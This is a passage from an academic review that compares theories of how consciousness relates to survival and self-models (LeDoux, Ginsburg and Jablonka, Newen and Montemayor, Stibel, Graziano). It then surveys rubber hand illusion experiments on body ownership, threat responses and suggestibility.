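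The self-model that Metzinger and Deane describe would matter to experience as a form of computation, while the body that Damasio describes would matter as a living organism. Functionalists, who emphasize the computation, and biological naturalists, who emphasize the organism, would disagree most clearly about a detailed computer simulation of an animal that kept its simulated temperature steady and fled from simulated predators. A functionalist could accept that the simulated animal feels afraid. A biological naturalist would object that nothing in the computer is in danger when the simulated animal dies.

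## Rival accounts of consciousness and survival

In *The function(s) of consciousness*, Lacalli argues that anyone who claims consciousness evolved because it serves survival must name a function that a conscious brain performs better than any brain without consciousness. Lacalli is confident that such a function exists, because a chance mutation or two might have produced one crude experience but is very unlikely to have produced a range of distinguishable ones, such as cold, hunger and the colour red. Natural selection must therefore have refined these experiences, which it could do only if they affected behaviour. However, selection could instead have refined the neural circuits that distinguish cold from hunger, and the experiences might have changed only because the circuits did.

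Fitch, Allen and Roskies, in their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on the subject, point out that if some function requires consciousness, a being without experience could not perform it, so there could be no zombie that behaved exactly like a person. Most of the theorists below propose such a function, though they disagree about whether it involves a self-model. Joseph LeDoux starts with the behaviour that, in his view, never needed consciousness.

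### Danger without fear

LeDoux spent decades tracing how a rat's brain responds to a sound the rat has learned to associate with a shock. The signal reaches the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, which makes the rat freeze and prepares its body for action. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) calls the amygdala part of a "defensive survival circuit" and rejects the conclusion many people drew from his work, that it is the brain's fear centre. He reserves the word "fear" for the feeling. Bacteria swim away from harmful molecules, and he sees no reason to think they are afraid. Every organism has to avoid harm, take in energy, balance its fluids and reproduce, but how it does these things depends on its body. Some mammals flee by running, for example, and others by flying.

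On his account, information about a threat takes two routes through a mammal's brain. One goes through the amygdala and produces the behaviour and bodily changes. The other goes to the cortex, which contributes to the feeling. People usually feel afraid when they freeze or flee because the same threat sets off both processes, not because the feeling causes the behaviour.

In LeDoux's theory, the feeling of fear requires further processing. The brain combines sensory information with memories of similar situations and signals from the aroused body to form an unconscious model of the situation. In humans, areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex then represent these states again, and only then does the person feel afraid. This makes it a higher-order theory, which holds that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents that state. LeDoux argues that no inborn fear state could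 cover everything people fear. A stranded climber may fear starvation, and a patient may fear a diagnosis, though neither is near a predator.

His evidence comes mainly from people, because they can say what they feel. When researchers showed participants threatening images too briefly to notice, their amygdalae and bodies responded, but they reported no fear, even when pressed. People with blindsight, who have lost conscious vision in part of the visual field through damage to the visual cortex, also showed amygdala and bodily responses to threats they could not consciously see. Some patients with a damaged amygdala still have emotional experiences.

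The evidence from amygdala damage is less clear than the other two kinds. *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* describes a patient, SM, whose amygdala was damaged on both sides of the brain. Researchers could induce every emotion they tried in SM except fear. In a later experiment, three patients with the same kind of damage inhaled carbon dioxide, and all three had panic attacks. The researchers suggested that carbon dioxide acts through signals from inside the body, whereas earlier experiments had relied on sights and sounds. So people can feel fear without an amygdala, but the amygdala may contribute to the feeling when the danger is outside the body. LeDoux accepts that it can contribute.

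LeDoux also thinks his distinction explains why drug companies have had so little success with new treatments for anxiety. The companies selected drugs that made rats less timid, and these drugs may calm a person's behaviour without making the person feel less anxious. This explanation is plausible, but drugs fail in human trials for many reasons.

These findings are good evidence that the first response to a threat does not depend on feeling afraid. They do not show what the feeling contributes afterwards, when someone who has jumped back from a snake decides to go home by another path. LeDoux thinks consciousness made new kinds of control possible. It may have helped early vertebrates find their way and forage, and it lets people anticipate possible futures. He therefore rejects only part of claim C. He thinks consciousness did not evolve to make survival behaviour possible, because that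 behaviour is as old as life, but that it may have persisted because it extended what animals could do.

LeDoux's account of when consciousness arose depends on the kind of consciousness. *The hatching of consciousness*, a review that discusses his book on the four-billion-year history of the brain, notes that he brings in subjective experience only when he reaches modern humans. In the 2022 article he speculates more freely, using three kinds of consciousness distinguished by the psychologist Endel Tulving. Anoetic consciousness is a vague background awareness of the surroundings or the body, and LeDoux thinks even early vertebrates may have had a primitive form of it. Noetic consciousness is awareness of facts, and other mammals may have it without words. Autonoetic consciousness is awareness of oneself as someone with a past and a possible future, which he links to the enlarged human prefrontal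 cortex and to language.

According to *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State*, LeDoux holds that all emotions are autonoetic. A person can recognise a snake as dangerous from general knowledge, but to be afraid they must also represent themselves as the one it may bite. On this view, an animal needs a self-model to fear a snake but not to escape from one. *The Affective Core of the Self* objects that this demands too much, because the emotional circuits of all mammals are fundamentally similar and any impulse to approach or avoid an object already involves an implicit sense of self. LeDoux could reply that anoetic awareness accounts for this implicit sense, since he thinks it is how people know, without reflecting, that their bodily states are their own.

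LeDoux's account would be undermined if removing awareness of a threat also removed the fast responses. Nobody has shown this, but researchers may have overestimated how often people are unaware, because someone who says they didn't see a face may have glimpsed it faintly. The theory's claim about the cortex is harder to refute. If patients without the relevant prefrontal areas still felt fear, that would seem strong evidence against it, but LeDoux allows that a higher-order theory could rely on other areas instead.

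### Learning as a sign of consciousness

Learning that something new is a threat seems to require more awareness than responding to an unseen threat. Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, recorded the brain activity of 81 people who listened to words and felt vibrations on their hands. At first, words for animals always came before a vibration on one hand, and words for clothing before a vibration on the other. In 110 of the next 220 trials, the researchers reversed the pairing and always followed it with a loud noise. Participants could predict the noise only from the combination of word and vibration, and nobody told them to look for a rule.

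When interviewed afterwards, 50 participants could describe the rule and 31 could not. Only the first group's brain activity showed signs of learning, such as a larger slow wave, which builds up before an expected event. Pavlov and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 30 studies that found no compelling evidence for threat conditioning in people who were unaware of the connection. But the people who noticed the rule were already paying more attention before the noises began, so attention may have produced both the learning and the awareness.

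Simple reflexes may be an exception. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, measured how much people sweated in response to a warning signal and how strongly they startled. The 16 participants who knew which signal meant danger learned to sweat in response to it, but the 18 who did not know failed to learn this. Startle conditioning did not depend on that knowledge. LeDoux's circuits may therefore learn simple things unconsciously, even if more complicated learning requires awareness.

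Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka built a theory of the origin of consciousness on a boundary of this kind. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, explain their method by comparing consciousness with life. Biologists do not agree on a definition of life, but they largely agree on a list of capacities that are jointly enough for it, including metabolism, reproduction and a boundary. Open-ended heredity, such as that of DNA, could not have arisen without systems that had all of these, so evidence of open-ended heredity is evidence that life had already begun. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose that unlimited associative learning marks the arrival of consciousness in the same way. It goes beyond ordinary conditioning in five respects:

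- The animal can learn about a combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a particular smell.
- The combination can be entirely new to it.
- It can build on what it has already learned. If the buzzing object signals a sting, then a place that signals the object can become a warning too.
- It can connect two events even if the first has ended before the second begins.
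- It can quickly revise the value of a stimulus or an action, as rats do when illness spoils their taste for a food.

Birch and colleagues argue that an animal could not learn like this without eight capacities that most researchers would accept as jointly enough for consciousness. For example, its brain must share information between the senses to combine a sight with a smell, and it needs selective attention to pick the buzzing object out from the background. The animal also needs to tell its own actions from other events, which takes something like the first-order self that Bennett and colleagues describe. The theory requires no other self, and this one does not predict what the animal's body will need or be able to do.

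Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods (such as honeybees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish can learn in this way. This would mean that consciousness arose at least three times. They base the conjecture on experiments that found the separate abilities, but nobody has tested a single species for all of them together. The absence of such learning would not prove that an animal lacks consciousness, because Birch and colleagues present it as a sign of consciousness, not a requirement for it.

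The theory supports claim C indirectly. Flexible learning helps animals find food and avoid enemies, and if the mechanisms behind it constitute consciousness, then selection for learning was also selection for consciousness. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose that associative learning helped drive the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, though they and their co-author Jonathan Birch concede that no experiment could test this. They are more hopeful about testing one supposed side effect of such learning. Animals that learn so readily will often flee from harmless things, which is stressful, so mechanisms for forgetting and for limiting stress should have evolved alongside it.

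The most direct test of the theory is whether people can learn in these five ways about a stimulus they do not consciously perceive, because another image masks it or because they have blindsight. If the theory is right, they should not be able to. *In the Blink of an Eye* reports that Robert Clark and Larry Squire found a division like the one the theory predicts. Their participants could learn without awareness when two events overlapped, but needed awareness when a gap separated them. Peter Lovibond and David Shanks argued that almost all studies of this kind used methods that tended to underestimate what participants knew. If they are right, learning about overlapping events may require awareness too, and the boundary would not lie where the theory puts it.

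Evidence that people can unconsciously link events across a delay would be more damaging to the theory. *Rapid Amygdala Responses during Trace Fear Conditioning without Awareness* describes an experiment designed to show such learning, in which masked faces were paired with delayed shocks. When participants saw the faces again, neither their expectations of a shock nor their skin responses initially distinguished the dangerous face from the safe one. This evidence is too weak to refute the theory. The experiment with words and vibrations is not a clear test either. Its rule depended on a combination of features, and only people who were aware of the rule learned it. That seems to support the theory, but the participants who failed had consciously perceived every word and vibration and lacked knowledge of the connection.

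Higher-order theorists such as LeDoux would not accept the theory even if it passed all these tests. They deny that the eight capacities are enough for consciousness, because an animal might have them all without representing its own mental states. A masking experiment could show that people need awareness to learn in a certain way, but a honeybee might still learn that way unconsciously.

### Pain as an alarm

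In their ALARM theory, Newen and Montemayor assign separate functions to three forms of consciousness. They think the oldest, basic arousal, met a more urgent need than flexible learning. A creature with only basic arousal feels pain, pleasure and similar states but cannot focus its attention. General alertness, the everyday consciousness of people, adds the ability to select one signal among several. Reflexive consciousness is general alertness directed at one's own mind or somebody else's.

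Basic arousal is useful when ordinary homeostasis is too slow. Sweating can cope with a gradual rise in temperature but not with a sudden blast of heat. In an emergency, the brain has to give the alarming signal full weight, drop whatever it was doing and get the body away. Newen and Montemayor accept that a reflex can do this, since people pull their hand from a hot stove before it hurts. In their view, the pain that follows leads the person to keep the hand away from the stove, rest it while it heals, and from then on avoid anything that hurts, even the first time they meet it.

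General alertness allows an animal to tolerate pain for a reason. Someone carrying a very hot plate might hold on because dropping it could injure other people or lead to being fired. With reflexive consciousness, they might hold on just to impress onlookers. Similarly, pain would eventually have got the woman with the infected tooth out of bed, but she needed a more advanced form of consciousness to get up before it returned.

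The theory draws on the anaesthetised macaques and the children without a cortex described in earlier sections. Newen and Montemayor also cite cats whose entire cortex had been removed. The cats still moved purposefully, found their way by sight and touch, and learned to use visual cues to choose the correct arm of a maze. Merker had used this kind of evidence before them, and LeDoux objects that it shows only that an animal is awake and responsive.

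It is also unclear whether pain has to be felt to do what Newen and Montemayor say it does. A signal that lasted as long as the injury could make an animal rest an injured leg, whether or not the leg hurt. Newen and Montemayor point out that people who cannot feel pain tend to die young, but these people usually lack the signals from injured tissue as well as the feeling, so their early deaths do not show which of the two matters. They also claim that basic arousal has the advantage of letting animals learn from a single event. Fruit flies can learn to avoid a smell after one shock, so either flies have basic arousal or this kind of learning does not require it.

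Newen and Montemayor use "self-model" to mean a representation of one's own beliefs and desires. They hold that it belongs only to reflexive consciousness and that children complete it at around age four. Simpler kinds of self-representation come much earlier. Four-month-old babies already behave differently when they see live video of themselves than when they see somebody imitating them, and at 18 months they will take a sticker off their own head after noticing it in a mirror. If experience begins with basic arousal, it does not depend on the self-model of a four-year-old. But it might still depend on a model of the body, which is all that claim B requires, and Newen and Montemayor do attribute a minimal representation of the self to basic arousal.

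A condition like blindsight, but for pain, would be a good test of the theory. If patients could not feel an injury but still protected it for weeks and learned to avoid new things that caused the same damage, the theory would be wrong about what pain does.

### Conflicts with something to lose

Stibel (2026), in *From chemistry to cognition*, proposes that consciousness is for settling conflicts between needs. He separates it from cognition, which he thinks evolved to reduce uncertainty about the world. In his account, consciousness grew out of the control processes that keep an organism intact, and he describes three levels of these processes.

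Proto-control began with the first cells and requires neither a representation of the self nor any experience. A membrane kept out harmful substances, compartments confined digestion to places where it could do no damage, and chemical tags marked worn-out parts for removal. Without such safeguards, a starving cell might digest its own machinery. Stibel compares a cell that consumes itself freely with one that burns its reserves first and breaks down only what it can spare. The first may reproduce faster for a while, but it lacks the parts to use food when food returns. The second will do better when feast and famine alternate.

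Meta-control is the control of controllers. As bodies grew more complex, they acquired separate systems for functions such as feeding, defence and temperature control, and these began to interfere with each other. The number of possible conflicts rises faster than the number of systems, since five systems form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Meta-control deals with conflicts by strengthening one system and inhibiting another, usually among a few neighbouring systems at a time.

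Settlement control becomes necessary when this is no longer reliable, because the situation is uncertain and a mistake could be permanent. The animal must then compare hunger, danger and fatigue on a common scale and commit its whole body to one course of action. When a hungry animal near a predator settles on retreat, it attends to the predator, its heart speeds up, its muscles prepare to run and it forms a memory of the episode. Stibel identifies this coordinated state with consciousness, if the animal has something to lose.

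The proviso brings in the self. A settlement needs an implicit self-model to determine whose interests count. But a self-model is not enough, because a system can represent itself as endangered when nothing is at risk. Its continued existence must actually depend on its own regulation. Stibel therefore denies consciousness to a software agent with a limited computing budget, because someone outside keeps the score and can reset it. A robot that must find its charger or shut down comes closer to meeting this condition, but it relies on people for its repairs and controllers. Stibel agrees with Damasio and Seth that feeling requires real stakes, but he doubts that it requires living material.

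The theory leads to six predictions, and Stibel proposes a test for each:

- **Constraint:** signs of conscious engagement should increase with conflict, uncertainty, delay and the risk of permanent harm, and not with the amount of sensory information. Researchers could vary the two independently. People's pupils already tend to widen when a choice is uncertain or demanding.
- **Comparability:** if something prevents the brain from comparing different signals, consciousness should suffer more than the processing of each signal. When people have to divide their attention, for example, they sometimes report the right features in the wrong combinations.
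- **Coordination:** attention, bodily arousal, readiness to move and memory should change together in ways that suit the task. Mere synchrony is not enough, because in some seizures brain activity becomes more synchronised while consciousness fades.
- **Loss:** consciousness should diminish when an animal has no need to settle conflicts or cannot do so. The proposed examples are sleep, anaesthesia and flow, the state of being absorbed in a well-practised activity.
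- **Species differences:** animals should be more conscious the better they can compare different needs on a common scale. Researchers could train animals to trade food against one danger and see whether what they learn carries over to another pair of needs.
- **Machines:** artificial agents should become conscious only if they have to maintain themselves under real and irreversible risk. Researchers could switch such risks on and off and see whether system-wide settlements develop.

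The prediction about species is the most useful for claim C because it tests more than whether animals can trade one need against another. A hermit crab might weigh shocks against shells with a rule that applies to nothing else. If what it learned about one conflict helped it with an unfamiliar one, it would probably have a common scale. But such a scale could work without conscious experience. Stibel similarly concedes that the proposed tests for machines could show that the conditions for consciousness were present, but not that the machine was conscious.

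The prediction about loss is the most vulnerable. Dreams can be vivid although the sleeper has nothing to decide about the real world, and a pianist in flow may lose all self-consciousness but still hears the music. Stibel could reply that he defines "conscious engagement" as the scope and depth of a settlement, not the vividness of an experience. But then engagement increases with the need for settlement by definition, and the prediction about constraint no longer tests anything. He lists several findings that would weaken the theory, including consciousness that persists when settlement fails and experience that grows more intense with sensory richness. For these to count against it, researchers need a measure of experience that does not already assume the theory.

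Stibel's account is the closest of these to the original hypothesis, since it gives both a self-model and survival an essential role. A settlement may have to be about the animal's own survival to guide the animal, but Stibel's account, like the original hypothesis, does not explain why the animal should feel anything.

### A model of attention

Michael Graziano also explains consciousness by a model in the brain, but this model represents attention. Signals in a nervous system compete for the brain's resources, and attention is the process by which some of them get more. *From Sponge to Human* (Graziano and Webb, 2017) starts with simple forms of attention, such as the way a crab's eye sharpens the edges in what it sees. Central control of attention came with the vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, in a part of the midbrain called the optic tectum. Mammals later added control by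 the cortex.

The brain uses a simplified model of the body to control the arm. Graziano and Webb think it likewise controls attention using a simplified model of attention, which they call the attention schema. This model tracks what attention is doing and what is likely to follow, but it leaves out neurons and synapses because the brain can shift attention without representing them.

Graziano and Taylor Webb use the example of a person looking at an apple. The person's brain has models of the apple and of the person, and an attention schema that describes how the two are related. If someone asks about the apple, the person can say that it is red and round. If someone asks how their mind is related to the apple, they will say that they are aware of it. If someone asks what this awareness is made of, they can report no physical properties, only that it is somewhere inside them and lets them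 react to the apple. They will also deny that they are just reading out information from a model, because the model does not represent itself as a model. Metzinger's transparency has the same effect. Like the illusionists, Graziano and Webb mainly explain why people are convinced that they have experience.

In attention schema theory, consciousness serves survival only indirectly. It evolved because it helps control attention, which is as useful for watching a predator as for following a conversation. A self-model also contributes, because people experience awareness as belonging to somebody, but the attention schema is a separate model. Graziano and Webb think almost every animal with a nervous system may have a simple attention schema, although awareness as people know it may be limited to mammals, birds and reptiles.

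Conant and Ashby's theorem does not establish that good control needs an internal model of this kind, so the attention schema needs evidence of its own. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) count it as an advantage that the theory explains why attention and awareness do not always match, since any model can be wrong about what it represents. This explanation is too easy, because an error in the model could explain any mismatch. According to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, Graziano and Sabine Kastner also appealed to neglect, a condition in which brain damage leaves people unaware of one side of space. They argued that people use the same mechanisms to work out what others are aware of and to represent their own awareness.

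A more demanding test follows from the model's purpose, which is to help control attention. A control system with a faulty model becomes less stable and easier to disturb, so people should control their attention less well when they attend to something without being aware of it. If they could hold their attention steady and redirect it just as easily without awareness, then either the attention schema would not help control attention or awareness would not depend on the schema.

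### No self, and perhaps no function

In global workspace theory, consciousness has a function but doesn't require a self. The brain runs many specialised processes at once, and information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely enough for memory, reasoning and speech to use it. According to Newen and Montemayor, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks this lets the brain hold information for as long as necessary, compress it and pass it on for further processing. The brain can broadcast information about the body or the self, as well as unrelated information such as the sight of a teacup. The theory makes claim C plausible, since sharing information helps an animal deal with new problems, but it doesn't give survival a special role. Vivid experience without any broadcast would count against the theory.

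Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is roughly the extent to which a system's parts affect one another as a whole and not just as separate pieces. Integration is therefore what consciousness is, not a function it performs. Newen and Montemayor point out that the theory's measure, Φ, takes no account of evolutionary advantages or disadvantages. The theory is still compatible with claim C, because if integrated brains do more with fewer cells, natural selection may have favoured them and therefore favoured consciousness. But the theory does not require consciousness to have a function, and it allows that a system with no self and no needs could be conscious. Finding a highly integrated brain in a person who was certainly unconscious would refute the theory. Stibel notes that a joint test of the two theories was inconclusive about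 where in the brain consciousness arises.

The philosopher David Rosenthal goes further and doubts that conscious mental states have any significant function. As Newen and Montemayor report, he agrees that an animal does better awake than asleep or unconscious. But he finds no credible benefit to a thought or perception being conscious, and suspects that conscious states are "by-products of psychological processes already in place". If he is right, claim C is false. He would have to change his mind if some useful ability disappeared whenever a perception stopped being conscious and nothing else about it changed. The masking experiments that Birch and colleagues propose look for such an ability, though a mask may also weaken the processing behind the perception.

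### Two imaginary creatures

The accounts differ most clearly over two creatures that may not exist. One is a forager that finds food, avoids enemies and copes with situations it has never met, but has no model of its own body, needs or abilities. The other is a sheltered creature that predicts its own states in detail, while caretakers meet all its needs and nothing it does can harm it. Most of the theorists do not discuss such cases, so the answers below are inferred from their theories.

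| Account | The forager: flexible survival, no self-model | The sheltered creature: a self-model, nothing at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Self-model hypothesis | Not conscious, and its flexibility would refute claim A | Conscious if having a self-model is enough; otherwise undecided |
| Survival circuits with higher-order awareness | Perhaps aware of its surroundings, but never afraid | Conscious if it represents its own mental states; it could fear an imagined danger |
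| Unlimited associative learning | Conscious if it learns in all five ways, which requires telling its own actions from other events | Undecided, because a self-model is not the marker |
| ALARM | May feel pain, but cannot reflect on its own beliefs and desires | Probably not conscious, because the later forms of consciousness build on the bodily alarm |
| Settlement of conflicts | Not conscious, because nothing ties its decisions to a self | Not conscious, because it has nothing to lose |
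| Attention schema | At most a simple awareness that belongs to nobody | Conscious if it also has a rich enough model of its attention |
| Global workspace | Conscious if its brain broadcasts information widely | Conscious if its brain broadcasts information widely |
| Integrated information | Conscious if its brain is integrated enough | Conscious if its brain is integrated enough |

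## How the brain marks out the body it protects

Researchers can test whether a self-model guides self-preservation by changing what a person's brain treats as part of their body. If it does, people should start to protect whatever the model newly includes, and they may neglect whatever it leaves out. The relevant part of the model underlies body ownership, the feeling that a body or limb is one's own.

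### One hand or two objects?

No single sense detects which objects belong to the body. Sight shows a hand on the table, touch registers contact with the skin, and proprioception (position sense) locates the hand from signals in the muscles and joints. These senses normally agree so well that ownership of the hand seems to need no explanation.

Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, describe an account called causal inference. On this account, the brain estimates whether what it sees and what it feels come from one hand or from two separate objects, and it combines the signals only if one hand is the better explanation. In terms of Bayes' theorem,

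odds of one hand after the signals = odds before × *p*(signals | one hand) / *p*(signals | two objects).

Suppose the odds are 1 to 4 that a lifelike rubber hand on the table is a person's own (the numbers here are invented). A brush strokes the rubber hand, and the person feels matching strokes at the same time. If such a match is 20 times as probable when the hand is the person's own as when it isn't, the odds rise to 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83. If the strokes don't match, and a mismatch is only half as probable when the hand is the person's own, the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.11.

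This account also explains why people with a less precise position sense should be easier to fool. Suppose a person sees a hand 17 cm from where they feel their real hand to be. If errors in judging the distance follow a normal distribution, a 17 cm gap is about 20 times more probable with a standard deviation of 8 cm than with one of 5 cm. The person with the larger standard deviation therefore has less reason to conclude that the seen hand and the felt hand are two objects.

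The role of interoception is less certain. *Absence of reliable physiological signature of illusory body ownership* (Critchley, Botan and Ward, 2021) cites evidence that a virtual hand can feel more like one's own if its colour pulses in time with one's heartbeat. It also cites a finding that people who are bad at counting their heartbeats are more easily persuaded that a false hand is theirs. But later researchers failed to replicate that finding, and *Influence of interoception and body movement on the rubber hand illusion* (Kaneno, Pasqualotto and Ashida, 2024) also reports no such link for the usual version of the illusion.

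### The rubber hand illusion

The psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen introduced the rubber hand illusion in 1998. Ten participants each rested their left arm on a small table, hidden behind a screen, and looked at a life-size rubber hand. The experimenters stroked both hands with paintbrushes, keeping the strokes as closely synchronized as they could. After ten minutes, the participants described the experience in their own words and answered questions about nine possible effects. They seemed to feel the brush they saw rather than the hidden one, and eight of the ten spontaneously described the rubber hand as their own.

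In a second experiment with longer stroking, participants closed their eyes and slid the right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with the left one. After the illusion, they stopped 23 mm closer to the rubber hand than before. This shift, called proprioceptive drift, was larger in people who said the illusion had lasted longer. A control group that received slightly mistimed strokes reported the illusion for 7 per cent of the session, compared with 42 per cent in the first group, and their judgements shifted 13 mm away from the rubber hand.

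According to Slater and Ehrsson, most people feel the illusion within about 10 to 15 seconds, but not if the two strokes are more than about 300 milliseconds apart. Brain scans during the illusion show increased activity in premotor and parietal areas that combine sight, touch and position sense.

Drift is a less direct measure of ownership than it seems. If vision were four times as precise as position sense and the brain combined them fully, the felt position of the hand would move four-fifths of the way to the rubber hand, or nearly 14 cm for a 17 cm gap. Actual drift is usually between 1 and 3 cm. Rohde, Wold and colleagues (2013), in *The Human Touch*, point to evidence that drift arises from the conflict between seen and felt position, whether or not the rubber hand feels like one's own. In *Shaping the bodily self*, people's attachment style, the way they relate to those close to them,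 affected drift but not the feeling of ownership.

### Threatening the false hand

Armel and Ramachandran (2003), in *Projecting sensations to external objects*, tested whether people would react to a threat to the false hand. They tapped and stroked each person's hidden hand while doing the same, in time, to a rubber hand or sometimes a table. Then they "injured" the rubber hand or the table and measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. It rose strongly, although nothing had happened to the real hand. Ramachandran, in *The Phantom Hand*, adds that people winced when an experimenter aimed a blow at the table.

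Armel and Ramachandran argue that the illusion is not just a learned association between the sight of the table and being touched. Seeing their real hand should not have prevented participants from learning that association, yet the illusion and the skin response were much weaker when the hand was visible. The illusion works with a table even though a table looks nothing like a hand, but other findings suggest that appearance matters. *Human bodies in virtual worlds*, a review of virtual reality experiments, reports that indirect measures of ownership, such as drift and skin conductance, changed in 9 of 19 experiments that varied how closely the virtual body resembled the real one.

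In *Threatening a rubber hand that you feel is yours* (2007), Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues used brain scans to study the same reaction. A threat to the rubber hand activated the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, areas associated with anxiety and interoception, about as much as a threat to the real hand did. The response was larger in people who felt more ownership of the rubber hand. Motor areas were also active, which the researchers interpreted as an urge to pull the rubber hand away. Critchley and colleagues cite evidence that people in this situation pull back their own hidden hand. This movement doesn't protect the rubber hand, but it would make sense if the brain treated the rubber hand as part of the body.

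People seem able to start reacting to threats to a rubber hand without reacting any less to threats to their real one. *The Illusion of Owning a Third Arm* reports an experiment with 44 people in which the rubber hand felt like an extra hand. When the experimenters threatened the rubber hand, skin conductance rose more after matched strokes than after mistimed ones. When they threatened the real hand, the timing of the strokes made no detectable difference.

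The feeling of ownership alone doesn't appear to change how the body regulates itself. Critchley and colleagues recorded heart rate, sweating and skin nerve activity in 37 people while trying to induce the illusion, without any threat. By their criteria, 24 people had the illusion, but the recordings did not differ between matched and mistimed strokes, or between people who had the illusion and those who did not. This counts against the idea that a changed self-model immediately alters the body's regulation, but not against the idea that ownership determines which threats matter.

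### Does the real hand grow cold?

In 2008 Lorimer Moseley and colleagues reported a more dramatic effect. People's real hands cooled during the illusion in six experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in *rubber hand illusion makes your real hand go colder*, from the International Association for the Study of Pain. Moseley and colleagues thought that people disowned the real hand when they adopted the false one, and that the body then regulated the disowned hand differently. If so, the self-model would determine which tissue the body keeps warm as well as what people flinch for.

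Rohde and colleagues tried to replicate the cooling. In their first two experiments, with 18 and 16 people, robot arms stroked both hands. Participants had the illusion, but their hands did not cool. In the third experiment, with another 18 people, a person did the stroking, as in Moseley's experiments. The stroked hand was on average 0.22 °C cooler than the other hand, but the difference between the illusion condition and a control condition without a rubber hand was not statistically significant. Being stroked by a person may therefore have cooled the hand.

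Other studies also weakened the claim. *Explaining Away the Body* found cooling in one experiment but not in two unusual variants of the illusion. *Hand Temperature Is Not Consistent With Illusory Strength* used thermal imaging and found no relationship between skin temperature and the reported strength of the illusion. Improbable Research's *Hand cooling from illusion not linked to change in body ownership* (2017) quotes an analysis of 167 people across five replications, which concluded that changes in hand temperature "are not causally related to changes in body ownership". Cooling is therefore poor evidence that the brain stops looking after a hand it no longer models.

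The illusion may still have weaker effects on the real hand. *Rubber Hand Illusion Reduces Discomfort Caused by Cold Stimulus* reports that a cold object bothers people less during the illusion, as one might expect if the hand mattered less to them. But Reader, Coppi and colleagues, in *No reduction in motor-evoked potential amplitude during the rubber hand illusion*, found no weakening of the real hand's motor-evoked potentials, the muscle responses that follow stimulation of the motor system. So even if people partly disown the hand, the pathway that moves it still seems to work normally.

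### How much is suggestion?

A weakness of all these experiments is that participants can often guess what they are supposed to feel. Someone who watches a brush stroke a rubber hand in time with their own may try to please the experimenter, or may unintentionally produce the experience they expect. Highly hypnotisable people can do this when a hypnotist suggests a sound or a touch, and the experience seems to them to happen by itself. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, call this ability phenomenological control.

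Lush and colleagues tested 353 students for hypnotisability and for the rubber hand illusion. Each additional point on a hypnotisability scale from 0 to 5 was associated with 0.57 more points on an illusion scale from −3 to +3, and with 0.58 cm more drift in the felt position of the real hand towards the rubber one. Hypnotisability accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in illusion ratings, but only 2 per cent of the variation in drift. The researchers also tried to change expectations by telling a third of the students that mistimed strokes would produce the stronger illusion. The instructions had no detectable effect on expectations, so the experiment could not show whether expectations cause the illusion.

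Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, reanalysed the same data. When they subtracted each person's ratings for mistimed strokes from their ratings for matched ones, the link with hypnotisability disappeared. They calculated that the data were 5.7 times more probable if there was no link than if there was one. Even the least hypnotisable quarter of participants reported the illusion when the strokes matched. The researchers concluded that the illusion itself comes from combining the senses, and that suggestible people give higher ratings to almost any odd experience, including the rubber hand beginning to look like their own.

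In their *Reply*, Lush and Seth (2022) objected that the subtraction removes the influence of expectation only if people expect the same from both kinds of stroking, and they don't. People who are good at phenomenological control might meet the expectation by having the experience, and others by giving the expected answers. Lush and Seth also pointed out that people's average agreement that the rubber hand felt like their own was only 0.7. Their model predicted a rating of at least 1 only for the most hypnotisable 31 per cent.

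The threat experiments face the same objection. Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021), in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures*, showed 140 people a one-minute video of the procedure and asked where their own hand would seem to be afterwards. The viewers predicted an average drift of 4.5 cm with matched strokes and 1.7 cm with mistimed ones. In a second study, 45 people correctly expected threats to affect skin conductance more after matched strokes. Imagination can also affect skin conductance. *Observing Virtual Arms that You Imagine Are Yours* found that people who imagined that virtual arms were their own responded more strongly when the arms were unexpectedly threatened.

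Slater and Ehrsson reanalysed Lush's data and found that matched strokes produced higher ratings and more drift at every level of hypnotisability. In their model, the timing of the strokes mattered two to three times as much as hypnotisability or expectation. Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari (2020), in *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights*, compared 21 highly hypnotisable people with 19 who were hard to hypnotise. The first group felt more ownership overall, but matching the strokes raised ownership by a similar amount in both. These results limit what suggestibility can explain, but a single rating of what people expect may not capture everything they have guessed.

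A better approach is to use tests in which participants can't easily guess the desired result. Ehrsson and colleagues cite experiments in which the illusion faded gradually as the delay between seen and felt strokes increased, and disappeared beyond 200 to 300 milliseconds. This resembles the time window in which neurons combine sight and touch. In *Conscious awareness, sensory integration, and evidence accumulation in bodily self-perception*, participants had to choose which of two rubber hands felt more like their own. When the experimenters rotated both hands by 90 degrees, into an anatomically implausible position, the choices fell to chance. The timing of the strokes still differed between the hands, so participants who were judging only the timing should have kept choosing correctly. Lush and Seth suspect that expectation can influence forced choices too, but it is harder to see how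 it would produce this pattern.

Animal studies are useful here because animals don't know what result the experimenter expects. Slater and Ehrsson cite recordings from monkeys in which neurons that combine sight and touch changed their responses to a false hand. *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* adapts the threat test for mice, which may not recognize a knife or needle as dangerous. Suggestion probably inflates people's ratings of ownership, and it could account for some of their sweating when an experimenter threatens the hand. But suggestion is unlikely to explain why a delay of a third of a second makes such a difference, or why similar effects occur in other species.

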